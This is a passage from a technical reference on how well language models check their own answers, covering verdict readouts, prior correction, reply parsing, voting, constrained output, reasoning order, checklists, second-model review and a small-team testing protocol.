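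These models are obsolete, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) names the two causes, which are still worth checking for. Misalignment means the reply starts with something other than a permitted label. Misinterpretation means it starts with a permitted label that doesn't express the verdict. For example, a self-check reply of "No errors found" approves the answer, but a first-token readout would record a rejection. The paper's remedy is prefilling, in which the software writes the opening words of the reply so that the label has to come next.

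### Models that open with formatting

*Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, a November 2026 study by Smith and Ferrie, shows that a faulty readout can look like the best one. Several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered each question. Each model then checked its own answer, and the system kept the answer with the highest score. The study measured how good the chosen answers were, not how many verdicts were right.

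The prompt asked for exactly "True" or "False" and warned the model that its answer might be wrong. Smith and Ferrie read the replies in several ways.

| Readout | Score |
|---|---|
| Keywords | 1 if the reply has only approving words, such as "true" or "accurate"; 0 for disapproval, doubt, a mixture or neither |
| First token | Probability of "True" at the start of the reply |
| Search | Probability of "True" at the last place where "true" or "false" appears |
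| All positions | Average normalised score wherever either word is among the 20 likeliest tokens |

They also tested normalised versions of the first-token and search readouts. The plain first-token version was best most often, but even the leading methods were best, or within half a point of the best, in only about 30% of the tests.

Smith and Ferrie consider that lead spurious. One of the models, GLM-4.6V, almost always began its reply with a formatting marker that opens a box and put its verdict inside, so "True" had almost no probability as the first token. In six published examples, GLM's first-token scores ranged from 0.0% to 2.6%. The search readout gave 82% or more in the five cases where GLM had written "True" and 18% in the one where it had written "False".

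Because the scores were near zero, the system almost never chose GLM's answers, which helped when GLM was paired with a better model. The table shows accuracy on MMMU, which covers many fields, and MathVista, which covers mathematics. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before replying.

| System | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| GLM alone | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 72.3% | 81.8% |
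| GLM and Qwen3.5, first token | 72.5% | 81.8% |
| GLM and Qwen3.5, search | 66.7% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.5 thinking alone | 67.7% | 81.7% |
| GLM and Qwen3.5 thinking, first token | 62.4% | 71.4% |
| GLM and Qwen3.5 thinking, search | 70.7% | 83.8% |

With the ordinary Qwen3.5, the first-token readout gave almost exactly Qwen's own accuracy. With the thinking version, whose replies begin with a special marker, it gave almost exactly GLM's. In both cases, the readout seems to have selected the same model's answer almost every time, regardless of which answer was right. The search readout did worse with the ordinary Qwen3.5, but with the thinking version it was more accurate than either model.

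A verdict read from the right position can be wrong. In the published examples, GLM endorsed five of its own answers, three of which were wrong, and rejected one, which was right. Smith and Ferrie still rate search as the best readout overall.

Normalising made the P(True) readouts worse in this study, contrary to earlier work. The keyword readout also did poorly, probably because it gives every accepted answer a score of 1 and so can't rank them. That would matter less in a self-check that only needs a yes or no.

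The verdict is harder to find when the reply contains reasoning. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests judging in general, looks for the digit after "Score:" and, if other methods fail, takes the last digit from 1 to 5 in the reply. Some providers report only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so a verdict word can be missing. The study gave missing digits a probability of 0.00001. A developer has to choose a value like this, and it affects the score most when the model is most certain.

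### Counting the leftover probability

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, keep the leftover probability. They had 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, label statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and the right label for those was "neither". The statements came from databases and a name generator, not from the models' own answers.

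The prompt offered six numbered options, and the readout turned the token probabilities into labels like this:

```
true    = P("1")
false   = P("2")
neither = P("3") + P("4")
abstain = all remaining probability
```

Options 5 and 6 were meant to catch models that weren't following the instructions. One of these options described the statement as true, false and neither at once. If most of the probability fell on these options or on unrelated tokens, the model counted as abstaining. In the "True" and "False" example above, the same approach would give 0.35 to acceptance, 0.30 to rejection and 0.35 to abstention. This is a better warning than a single score of 0.54 because it shows how much of the probability fell outside the two answers.

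The researchers also replaced "correct" and "incorrect" in the instructions with "true" and "false". The permitted replies were numbers in both versions, so this changed the question but not the tokens that the readout compared. In a third version, they shuffled the option numbers.

Small changes like these sometimes had a large effect, and the Qwen models seemed the most sensitive. The differences were slight on medical statements. They were generally small on word meanings, except for the Qwen base models. Shuffling the numbers appeared to hurt post-trained models on the city statements. The researchers discuss the changes together and don't single out "correct" or "true" as the better word.

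Models also tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

### Correcting for a favoured word

A model may give "True" more probability than "False" independently of the answer being judged. The simplest correction is to estimate this preference, called a prior, and divide it out. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) did this, estimating the prior by replacing the content of the prompt with uninformative text such as "N/A".

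Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.30 when the question and answer are both "N/A". The odds then favor "True" by two to one before the model sees a real question. In the earlier example, the odds for "True" were only 0.35 to 0.30, or about 1.17 to one. Dividing 1.17 by 2 gives corrected odds of 0.58 to one, or a score of 0.37, so the answer fails.

But "N/A" isn't always neutral. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that it pushed one model toward positive labels, and that random words from the same subject area worked better. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found another problem in tasks that compare two texts. When both are "N/A", they match, so the model may treat one as supporting the other. A self-check, which compares a question with an answer, could have the same problem.

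Batch calibration instead uses the average score over a batch of real items as the neutral point. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that all these corrections give a positive label when the log-odds exceed a reference point, and differ only in how they set that point. For a check with two fixed labels, correcting the prior is therefore the same as moving the threshold.

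Using the batch's average score as the cutoff is risky when most answers are right. With 1,000 answers and a verifier whose d' is 1.28, as in the earlier example, this cutoff accepts about 51% of the answers whether 700 or 900 are right. It rejects 35% of the right answers in the first case and 45% in the second.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, set the cutoff using 100 labelled questions in which each possible reply was correct equally often. They tested 12 open models on answering questions rather than judging answers. The main prompts included two worked examples.

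The Llama 3.1 8B base model was 59% accurate on yes-or-no reading questions. Its accuracy rose to 71% with the "N/A" method, 86% with the batch average and 88% with the labelled questions. The post-trained version started at 87% and gained only 2 to 3 points with any method. On three other sets of yes-or-no questions, the base model gained 6 to 12 points, and the choice of method made little difference.

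The corrections rarely carried over to new conditions. Bhatt and Ivanova called a transfer successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. The success rate was only 10% for transfers to a different prompt format, 10% for a different model and 22% for a different dataset. A developer who rewords a self-check should therefore set the cutoff again.

A cutoff that suits a balanced set also may not be the best for the real mix of answers. In the 1,000-answer example, moving Prompt A's cutoff to the neutral point (a c of 0) would raise precision from 81% to 87% but lower the share of correct verdicts from 78% to 74%. Which is better depends on how harmful false acceptances are compared with false rejections, which an estimate of the model's word preference doesn't measure.

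### Finding the verdict in a written reply

Small mistakes in parsing a reply can reverse the verdict. The software in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) searched a judge's reply for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the software recorded every rejection as an acceptance. The researchers noticed the error because the totals contradicted transcripts they had read. They fixed it by matching whole words and searching for "INCORRECT" first. This fix wouldn't catch "not correct", which needs its own rule.

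When a reply contains more than one verdict word, the result also depends on which one the parser uses. Suppose the proposed answer to the peach question is Georgia, and the model replies "It is true that Georgia is called the Peach State, but the proposed answer is false." A parser that uses the first verdict word, "true", records a yes, while one that uses the last, "false", records a no.

*SEPAL* (2026) handles replies in a sensible order for tasks that include yes-or-no questions. Its parser removes the model's thinking, looks for an explicit final answer near the end, and takes the last match of the most reliable kind. It ignores a "yes" or "no" that is only part of an explanation. If nothing matches, it marks the reply as invalid.

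Even careful parsers can extract different answers from the same reply. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives an example in which one extraction rule took an answer from the model's thinking and missed the final answer, which had unexpected formatting.

A second model can also read the reply, as in Huang's study of moral dilemmas. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compared this with parsing on replies that judged whether code had a security flaw. Where a reply had a clear verdict line, the readings from three models typically matched it in 97% to 99.9% of replies. The exception was an altered version of gpt-oss-20b, which labelled nearly everything "vulnerable". The readings matched its verdict line in only 63% to 66% of replies, so its analysis often pointed to a different conclusion.

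### Taking a vote

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts reduces random variation, but it can also strengthen a bias toward one verdict. If a verifier has an 80% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer each time, and its verdicts are independent, a majority vote over five verdicts will accept that answer 94% of the time.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that majority voting didn't help multimodal verifiers that leaned toward approval. Using the share of favourable verdicts as a calibrated score did help, because calibration moves the cutoff away from one half.

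In the same invented case, if the verifier accepts a right answer 95% of the time, right and wrong answers would both nearly always pass a majority vote of five. If all five verdicts had to be favourable, the right answer would pass 77% of the time and the wrong one 33%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because models tend to repeat their mistakes.

### Replies the software can't read

A reply may be a refusal, have broken formatting or lack a verdict, and the software still has to handle it. Suppose the software can't read 20% of the replies to Prompt A in the 1,000-answer example, and that this happens equally often whatever the verdict would have been.

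| Unreadable replies count as | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unreadable replies | 90% | 50% | 78% | 81% |
| Rejections | 72% | 40% | 68% | 81% |
| Acceptances | 92% | 60% | 76% | 78% |
| Missing | 90% | 50% | 78% of 800 | 81% |

Counting every failed parse as "no" lowers the acceptance rate from 78% to 62% and rejects another 126 right answers. Precision stays the same, so a developer who watched only precision would miss the problem. The computed d' falls from 1.28 to 0.84, even though the model is just as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones.

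The code-security study suggests that models break the format even when they don't mean to reject, which makes it inaccurate to treat all failures as rejections. About 5,200 replies had no verdict line. The models that read them classified 44% to 57% as "vulnerable" and 43% to 55% as "not vulnerable", so any rule that gave all of them the same verdict would have been wrong about roughly half.

Failure rates also differ between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the software couldn't read about 24% of one judge's verdicts but almost none of another's. The cause was a fault in how the first judge's text was generated, so comparing the two judges without correcting for it would have been unfair. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes a judge whose replies were nearly always readable, except when it had to reason step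 by step in Greek. Some judges in that study also returned correctly formatted but empty replies, which a simple format check would pass.

One way to report the uncertainty from unreadable verdicts is to give a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does this when measuring how often rewriting a judge's instructions changed its verdict. The lower end of the range leaves out unreadable comparisons, and the upper end counts each one as a change. For one Gemini model, 153 of 735 comparisons were unreadable, so the upper end would be 21% even if none of the readable verdicts had changed.

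In other studies the rule makes no difference. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) had a rule to count unreadable judgements as failures, but none of its 72,620 judgements were unreadable. Reporting the number of unreadable replies shows whether the rule could have affected the results.

Refusals need to be counted separately. Bellibatlu and colleagues classify the result of every call as a verdict, a refusal or a malformed reply, because rewording the prompt can change whether a judge model answers at all. They also note that software that recognises only one company's refusal signal would report no refusals from other companies' models.

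### Forcing a valid verdict

Software can prevent most parse failures by restricting what the model can write. At each step, it blocks every token that would break a fixed format, such as JSON, which stores data in named fields. *ClaimDB* (2026) explains that a model restricted to three labels always returns one of them. The later experiments in *Pinned and Still Unstable* used such a format, and at least 99.8% of the verdicts were valid.

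A valid verdict can still be a poor reflection of the model's probabilities. In the opening example, if the software permits only "True" and "False", the model picks "False" at temperature zero, and the verdict doesn't show the probability on "The" and "true". Even a model with 97% of its probability on other tokens would return a valid verdict.

Restricting the tokens can also reduce accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

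*The Format Tax* (2026) found that open models performed worse in most tests when asked to reply in a set format, whether or not the format was enforced. Letting the model reason freely before it filled in the format recovered most of the loss. Recent closed models had little or no loss.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also found that enforcement had little effect on GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, changing the accuracy of the values they returned by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. None of these three studies tested self-checks, where the output is a single word and enforcement may affect accuracy differently. Enforcement also lowered the share of GPT-5.4 replies that passed the benchmark's JSON check from 87% to 81%, so a developer who relies on a provider's enforcement should still count the failures.

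## Does reasoning or a more specific test make the verdict more reliable?

When a self-check accepts too many wrong answers, a developer can let the model reason before it decides, ask it a narrower question, or bring in another model. Each option requires extra computation and can make the check reject more right answers.

### Reasons before the verdict or after it

A prompt can ask for a verdict alone, a verdict followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a verdict. The next two prompts differ only in whether the verdict or the reasons come first.

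```
Is the proposed answer correct? Answer "Yes" or "No", then explain why.
```

```
Is the proposed answer correct? Explain your reasoning, then answer "Yes" or "No".
```

A model generates each token based on the text before it. With the first prompt, the model writes "Yes" or "No" before the explanation, so the explanation can't change the verdict and will usually support it even when it's wrong. With the second prompt, the reasoning comes first and can affect the verdict. Models that think at length before their visible reply are an exception, because they reason before the verdict with either prompt.

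When reading published results, it matters whether the model gave its reasoning before or after the verdict. In their study of self-checks on medical images, Jin and colleagues asked for the verdict first, then a confidence score and a "brief justification", so the justifications couldn't have improved the verdicts.

A model that reasons before giving its verdict may still be defending a first impression. If the reasoning opens with "The answer is correct because", the model has in effect already given its verdict. The proposed answer can create that first impression. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases where Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer and replaced it with a rival answer to the same question. The model also accepted the rival in 73% of these cases. Where one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

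Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared an immediate verdict with one read from the finished reply. They studied judging in general, with judges choosing between two responses. In 924 comparisons, the judge didn't start its reply with a verdict. In these cases, a choice forced from the first token's probabilities changed 89.7% of the time when the responses swapped places, while the choice in the finished reply changed 47.5% of the time.

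The finished replies therefore depended much less on position, but they were hardly more accurate. In seven of ten conditions, the readout changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Judges opened with one letter and then argued for the other on at most 5.5% of pairs. Their first choices may usually have been sound, or the rest of the reply may have supported whichever letter came first. This figure doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

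### Turning reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison than testing two different models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters both ways. The models judged pairs of responses from three benchmarks, and the paper compared their choices with the benchmarks' labels.

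Reasoning helped most on mathematics and programming, where a judge often has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on knowledge and safety questions and sometimes made the judgements worse. Zhang and colleagues found individual cases where reasoning could bring in irrelevant considerations. Larger models also had less to gain from reasoning because they judged better without it.

*Multi-Crit* (2025) found a similar pattern in judges that handle images. Extended reasoning clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters but did little for larger ones, and *Multi-Crit* warns that it may amplify the larger models' biases. The InternVL3.5 comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because that model can switch reasoning on and off. The Qwen3-VL comparison used two separately trained versions, so reasoning wasn't the only difference.

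A better prompt may not make up for missing reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gave Qwen3 models without extended reasoning aids such as worked examples and grading criteria, but they remained less accurate than the versions with reasoning. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% accuracy on some difficult tasks.

Asking for an explanation can also make verdicts more consistent. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* removed the explanation that normally came before the verdict, most judges became less consistent. On hard comparisons, however, the strongest models stayed as consistent or became more so. A judge can be consistently wrong, so this doesn't show that those models judged more accurately without explaining themselves.

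These studies support having a model reason before giving a verdict when the work has steps to check. They provide less support for doing so with a short factual answer, where the model may not know the fact. They also tested judging in general rather than self-checking specifically. Zhang and colleagues' results can't show whether reasoning makes a self-check stricter or more lenient, because choosing between two responses involves no criterion for accepting a single answer.

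### When the answer comes with its own reasoning

A verifier may also read reasoning that it didn't produce for the check, such as the working in a solution. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such text in their September 2026 study of restaurant recommendations by adding a "procedural trace", a list of the steps that the recommending assistant had supposedly taken. The traces came from templates, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a verifier itself reasoning for longer.

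The table shows the averages for all five judges when the restaurant reviews didn't say which restaurant they described. It reverses the sign of the study's criterion, so a higher c means a stricter judge, as elsewhere in this reference.

| Trace | Mistakes caught | Right recommendations rejected | Correct verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
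| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of checking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

The judges became stricter as the traces became more detailed, and d' showed no steady decline. They caught nearly every mistake at every level of detail, so the extra strictness mainly caused more false rejections. The high catch rates also mean that the d' values depend partly on how the researchers adjusted rates close to 100%. The researchers estimate that the detailed trace would be worth using only if a missed mistake were about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

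The judges rejected correct answers partly because they couldn't match the reviews to the restaurants. With the most elaborate trace, naming the restaurant beside each review lowered the false rejection rate of Qwen3-next-80B, the most affected model, from 96% to 65%. But even with the names, adding that trace raised the model's rate from 25% to 65%.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* found the opposite shift. Plausible explanations lowered the average criterion of its 14 judges by about 0.4, with no clear change in average d'. The judges rejected fewer wrong answers, but their false rejection rate also fell, from 23% to about 12%. Explanations taken from other questions made all 14 judges stricter, so the judges were responding to the content of the explanations and not just their presence.

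The studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results are opposite. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues warned their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to verify its claims, so a longer trace gave the judges more claims to doubt. A developer can't assume that showing the verifier a solution's working will make it stricter or more lenient. The verifier may need the working to find an error in a proof, but when it can check an answer directly, it's worth testing the check with and without the working.

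### Solving the problem again

If seeing the proposed answer biases the verifier, one remedy is to hide it. The model solves the problem again in a fresh conversation, and the original answer passes if the two answers match. This catches a mistake only if the model doesn't repeat it.

In Jin and colleagues' medical study, 79% of new attempts at wrongly answered questions repeated or fitted the original error, and about 8% were right. Answering the question again as a self-check accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while asking directly whether the answer was correct accepted 68% to 76%.

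A new attempt was more useful as a second check. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, the researchers ran the ordinary check first, then rejected an accepted answer if a new attempt gave a different one. The false acceptance rate fell from 72% to 65%, while the false rejection rate rose from 15% to 19%. Balanced accuracy improved by about 2 percentage points.

Solving the problem again should help more when the original mistake was careless than when the model lacks a fact or misreads an image. It also doesn't reliably protect against a persuasive explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested solving the problem before judging the answer and prompts that urged caution, and found the benefits limited or inconsistent.

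Checking a proposed answer can, however, help a model solve the problem. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) had models check a trial answer before working out their own. In their example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The trial answer is that the ball costs $1, but then the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. Checking this obviously wrong answer makes the model write down both conditions, so it is less likely to give the tempting answer of 10 cents.

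Wu and Yao used "1" as the trial answer for every mathematics problem. Across eight open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, this gave better final answers than ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used 37% to 46% more output tokens. The improvement was smaller on graduate-level science questions. Wu and Yao measured the final answers, not the verdicts on the trial answers, so the results don't show that self-checks would become more accurate.

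### Replacing "is it correct?" with narrower questions

A checklist replaces one broad judgement with several smaller ones. The model can answer each question in a separate call, or it can read the whole list and return a verdict for each item in one reply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* calls these per-criterion judging and whole-rubric judging. Separate calls cost more, but they prevent one answer from affecting the next.

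Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, split instructions into individual requirements. If a user asks for a cheerful paragraph that contains a particular word, code can search for the word while a language model judges the tone. A logic solver then combines the results, which also allows for requirements linked by "or" or "if". On 820 labelled examples, the system did much better than a language model judging everything at once. But it used code and a solver as well as smaller questions, so splitting the task may not account for all of the gain.

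*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows how much the choice of question can matter. It examines explanations of why a system denied a request. If the system had two reasons and the explanation gives only one, the explanation is true, but a person who fixes only that problem will still be refused. The study asked three judges whether the stated reasons were true and, separately, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed.

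The judges' ratings of whether the reasons were true barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. When asked whether the advice would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The two questions have different right answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. It suggests asking about the outcome that matters to the user, if the model is strong enough to predict it.

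Questions in the same prompt can also affect each other. When Luna rated overall quality in a separate call, the AUROC of those ratings fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its score on the outcome question hardly changed. So some of the quality rating's apparent value came from answering the outcome question first.

A checklist can make a check stricter than its designer intended. If an answer must pass five questions, and each independently fails 5% of right answers, the checklist will reject about 23% of right answers. Splitting a check into several questions also does little for an answer that contains only one fact. A checklist for the peach question could include whether California is a US state, but it would still have to include whether California produces the most peaches.

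### Testing one difference between two answers

A narrower question helps most when its answer would settle which of two possibilities is right. Jin and colleagues showed this using medical images in which a box marked a region. They asked five models whether claims about the box's position, such as "left" or "right", were correct. The models gave a correct verdict in 57% of attempts when given the relevant coordinate, 48% when given no coordinate, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant.

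More visual detail alone didn't reliably help. In another test, cropping the image to the relevant region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 14 percentage points, but it lowered acceptance of right answers by 24. In the coordinate test, only 60% of these small models' readable verdicts were correct, even with the coordinate that settled the question.

The researchers used this idea in a method called MirageCheck, which re-examines only answers that the ordinary self-check has accepted. The same model performs every step but sees only some of the information at each one. Suppose an X-ray shows one side of the chest completely white, and the model has answered that a large amount of fluid has collected around the lung. The method could proceed as follows.

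| Step | What the model sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| New attempt | The image and the original question | A rival answer: a collapsed lung |
| Contrast | Both answers, but not the image | "Has the windpipe shifted toward the white side or away from it?" |
| Measure | The image and the new question, but neither answer | "Away from it" |
| Bind | The observation and both answers in random order, without saying which came first | "Fluid", so the acceptance stands |

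A large collection of fluid pushes the windpipe away, while a collapsed lung pulls it closer. If the observation had been "toward it", the system should have chosen the collapsed lung in the last step and would then have withdrawn its acceptance. The rival answer doesn't need to be right, because the system only uses it to choose what to look for.

MirageCheck had a lower false acceptance rate than every alternative on all five datasets. The strongest alternative, from *Let's Think in Two Steps*, has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer. Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than this method's, but the averages in their main results differ by 19.4 points (39.5% for MirageCheck and 58.9% for the alternative).

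MirageCheck also rejected many more right answers than the ordinary check did. On PMC-VQA, it rejected 31% of right answers, compared with 15% for the ordinary check. The averages across all five datasets imply false rejection rates of about 16% for the ordinary check, 26% for the strongest alternative and 38% for MirageCheck.

Much of the change was therefore a shift in criterion. From these averages, the criterion c rose from about −0.8 with the ordinary check to roughly zero with MirageCheck, while sensitivity, d', rose from about 0.4 to 0.6. Moving the ordinary check's cutoff to the neutral point would have raised its balanced accuracy from 55.5% to about 57.5%. MirageCheck reached 61.2%, so it also added some information. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was 51.8%, hardly better than guessing.

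Hiding the answers during the observation step seems to matter, since the false acceptance rate rose by 3 points when the researchers showed both answers. Revealing in the last step which answer was the original had a smaller effect that could have been chance.

MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer on the two datasets where the researchers counted all the calls. A majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. This is a weak test of extra computation because the repeated checks ran at temperature zero and would have varied little. The comparison also covers only the 46% of cases in which all three tested methods returned a verdict.

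In the five-round experiment described earlier, the ordinary check's feedback made the models' answers less accurate overall. MirageCheck prevented this loss, but accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began. The method would also be hard to use for the peach question. The model could generate a question about which state's harvest is larger, but without a source to consult, it would have to answer from the same memory that produced the original answer.

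### Bringing in a second model

A second model may have information that the first lacks and that no change of prompt can provide. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, as Prompt A did in the 1,000-answer example, and their mistakes are independent. A system that requires both to accept would accept 81% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Its d' would be 1.55, compared with 1.28 for either verifier alone. If the two always made the same mistakes, d' would stay at 1.28.

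Lu and colleagues found that verifiers gained most from checking answers from other model families, which suggests that some of this independence exists. Song's October 2026 study examined how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Of the 150 planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found 35, only one of them found another 50, and neither found the remaining 65. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share found by at least one model from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

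The best reviewer depended on the material. Claude had the highest F1 score on code, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 led on technical documents by 42.1% to 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work, so a different model is not always a better reviewer.

The headline comparison also came from one of the more favourable runs. Across all the runs, a Claude and GPT-5.4 pair found 45% to 57% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. On the pieces that allowed a direct comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's original output.

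A second model can raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers, or 9.4%, to such gaps. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool didn't exist. The classification relied on keywords and wasn't checked by hand, and some of the other "false" alarms may have been real errors that Song hadn't planted. Still, any reviewer whose training ended before a product appeared could plausibly make this mistake.

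Song also reanalysed older data in which models judged whether whole responses contained errors. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of faulty responses caught by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Both catches and false alarms rose for GPT-4's responses and fell for Llama 2's. A change in the criterion for flagging a response would produce this pattern, so a study of a second reviewer needs to report false alarms along with the errors found.

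### Combining verifiers without an answer key

A system with several verifiers can average their verdicts or take a vote, but this gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. Labelled answers would show which verifiers to trust. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates each verifier's reliability without labels, from how the verifiers agree and disagree.

To see how this can work, record each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as −1. If two verifiers' mistakes are independent once the correctness of the answer is fixed, their covariance, which measures how far their verdicts move together, is:

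```
cov(j, k) = (1 − b²)(2πj − 1)(2πk − 1)
```

Here π is a verifier's balanced accuracy, and b is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A verifier that guesses has a π of 0.5, so its covariance with every other verifier is zero.

Suppose half the answers are right, so b is 0, and three verifiers have covariances of 0.48 (first and second), 0.16 (first and third) and 0.12 (second and third). Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the last gives 0.64, which is the square of 2π − 1 for the first verifier. If most of the verifiers are better than chance, 2π − 1 must be 0.8 rather than −0.8, so the first verifier's balanced accuracy is 90%. When b is unknown, we can estimate it from the joint pattern of the three verifiers' verdicts.

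When verifiers make the same mistakes, their agreement causes the calculation to overestimate their accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that shared mistakes are common with language models. Their method therefore adjusts each verifier's cutoff to reduce detectable signs of dependence between verifiers, then uses the estimated accuracies to decide how to combine the original scores.

In one test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond. An answer picked at random would have been right 42.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of up to 33 verifiers raised this to 57.6%, and FUSE raised it to 64.4%, about the same as a method that had labels for 5% of the questions. The verifiers included reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers.

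The gain was smaller on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 50 answers to each of 649 questions, and seven models judged the answers. FUSE picked a right answer 54.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a plain average and 52.1% for a random pick. The test included only questions with at least one right answer among the 50. On a set of Olympiad problems where the verifiers were about equally good, FUSE and the plain average both scored 63.8%.

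FUSE always picks the highest-scoring answer, even when every candidate is wrong. To accept or reject a single answer, a system would also need a cutoff score, which these tests didn't evaluate. Asking one model the same question in several ways wouldn't be a good substitute for using different verifiers, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes and FUSE could count that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

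## How should a self-check be tested, corrected and reported?

A small team can test a self-check on a few hundred of the model's own answers if someone marks each answer right or wrong. Marking takes the most work, but nothing can replace it, because a model can give the same wrong verdict no matter how often the team asks or how the question is worded.

### A test for a small team

The team first draws questions at random from those the system will receive. The model answers them with its usual settings, and a person who hasn't seen the verdicts marks the answers, or software compares them with an answer key. The test needs the model's own answers because models tend to be more lenient toward their own mistakes than toward other models' mistakes. The model then checks every answer with eight prompts, each sent twice.

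| Prompts | What changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | Nothing between the two runs | Repeat agreement |
| Four paraphrases | The wording | How much wording changes verdicts, beyond the model's own noise |
| Reversed question | "Correct" becomes "incorrect" | A lean toward yes or no |
| Swapped options | "Yes" or "No" becomes "No" or "Yes" | A lean toward the first or last option |
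| Reversed and swapped | Both | Whether a lean belongs to the word or its position |

That makes 16 calls per answer, or 4,800 short calls for 300 answers. The team can use the labels to calculate H and F for each prompt and see whether changing the prompt moved the criterion or changed discrimination.

Five wordings can reveal a problem, but they can't measure precisely how much wording matters in general. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated 200 studies, each with 210 responses and three wordings. In one scenario, the estimated effect of wording was right on average, but its standard deviation across studies was as large as the effect. Adding responses would do little to reduce this variation, because it comes from using so few wordings.

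The next table shows how precisely a sample measures H and F. Its 95% intervals use the Wilson method, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends for small samples of yes-or-no results.

| Labelled answers of that kind | F measured at 50% | F measured at 20% | H measured at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33–67% | 10–37% | 74–97% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 13–29% | 83–94% |
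| 200 | 43–57% | 15–26% | 85–93% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 16–24% | 87–93% |

A reasonable minimum for the test is about 100 wrong answers. A model that is right 70% of the time produces that many in about 330 answers, but one that is right 95% of the time needs 2,000. The team can add harder questions to find mistakes faster, though those mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than usual. If the model writes several answers to each question, the team has to calculate the intervals using the question as the unit, because answers to the same question tend to share mistakes.

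### Choosing a prompt and a cutoff

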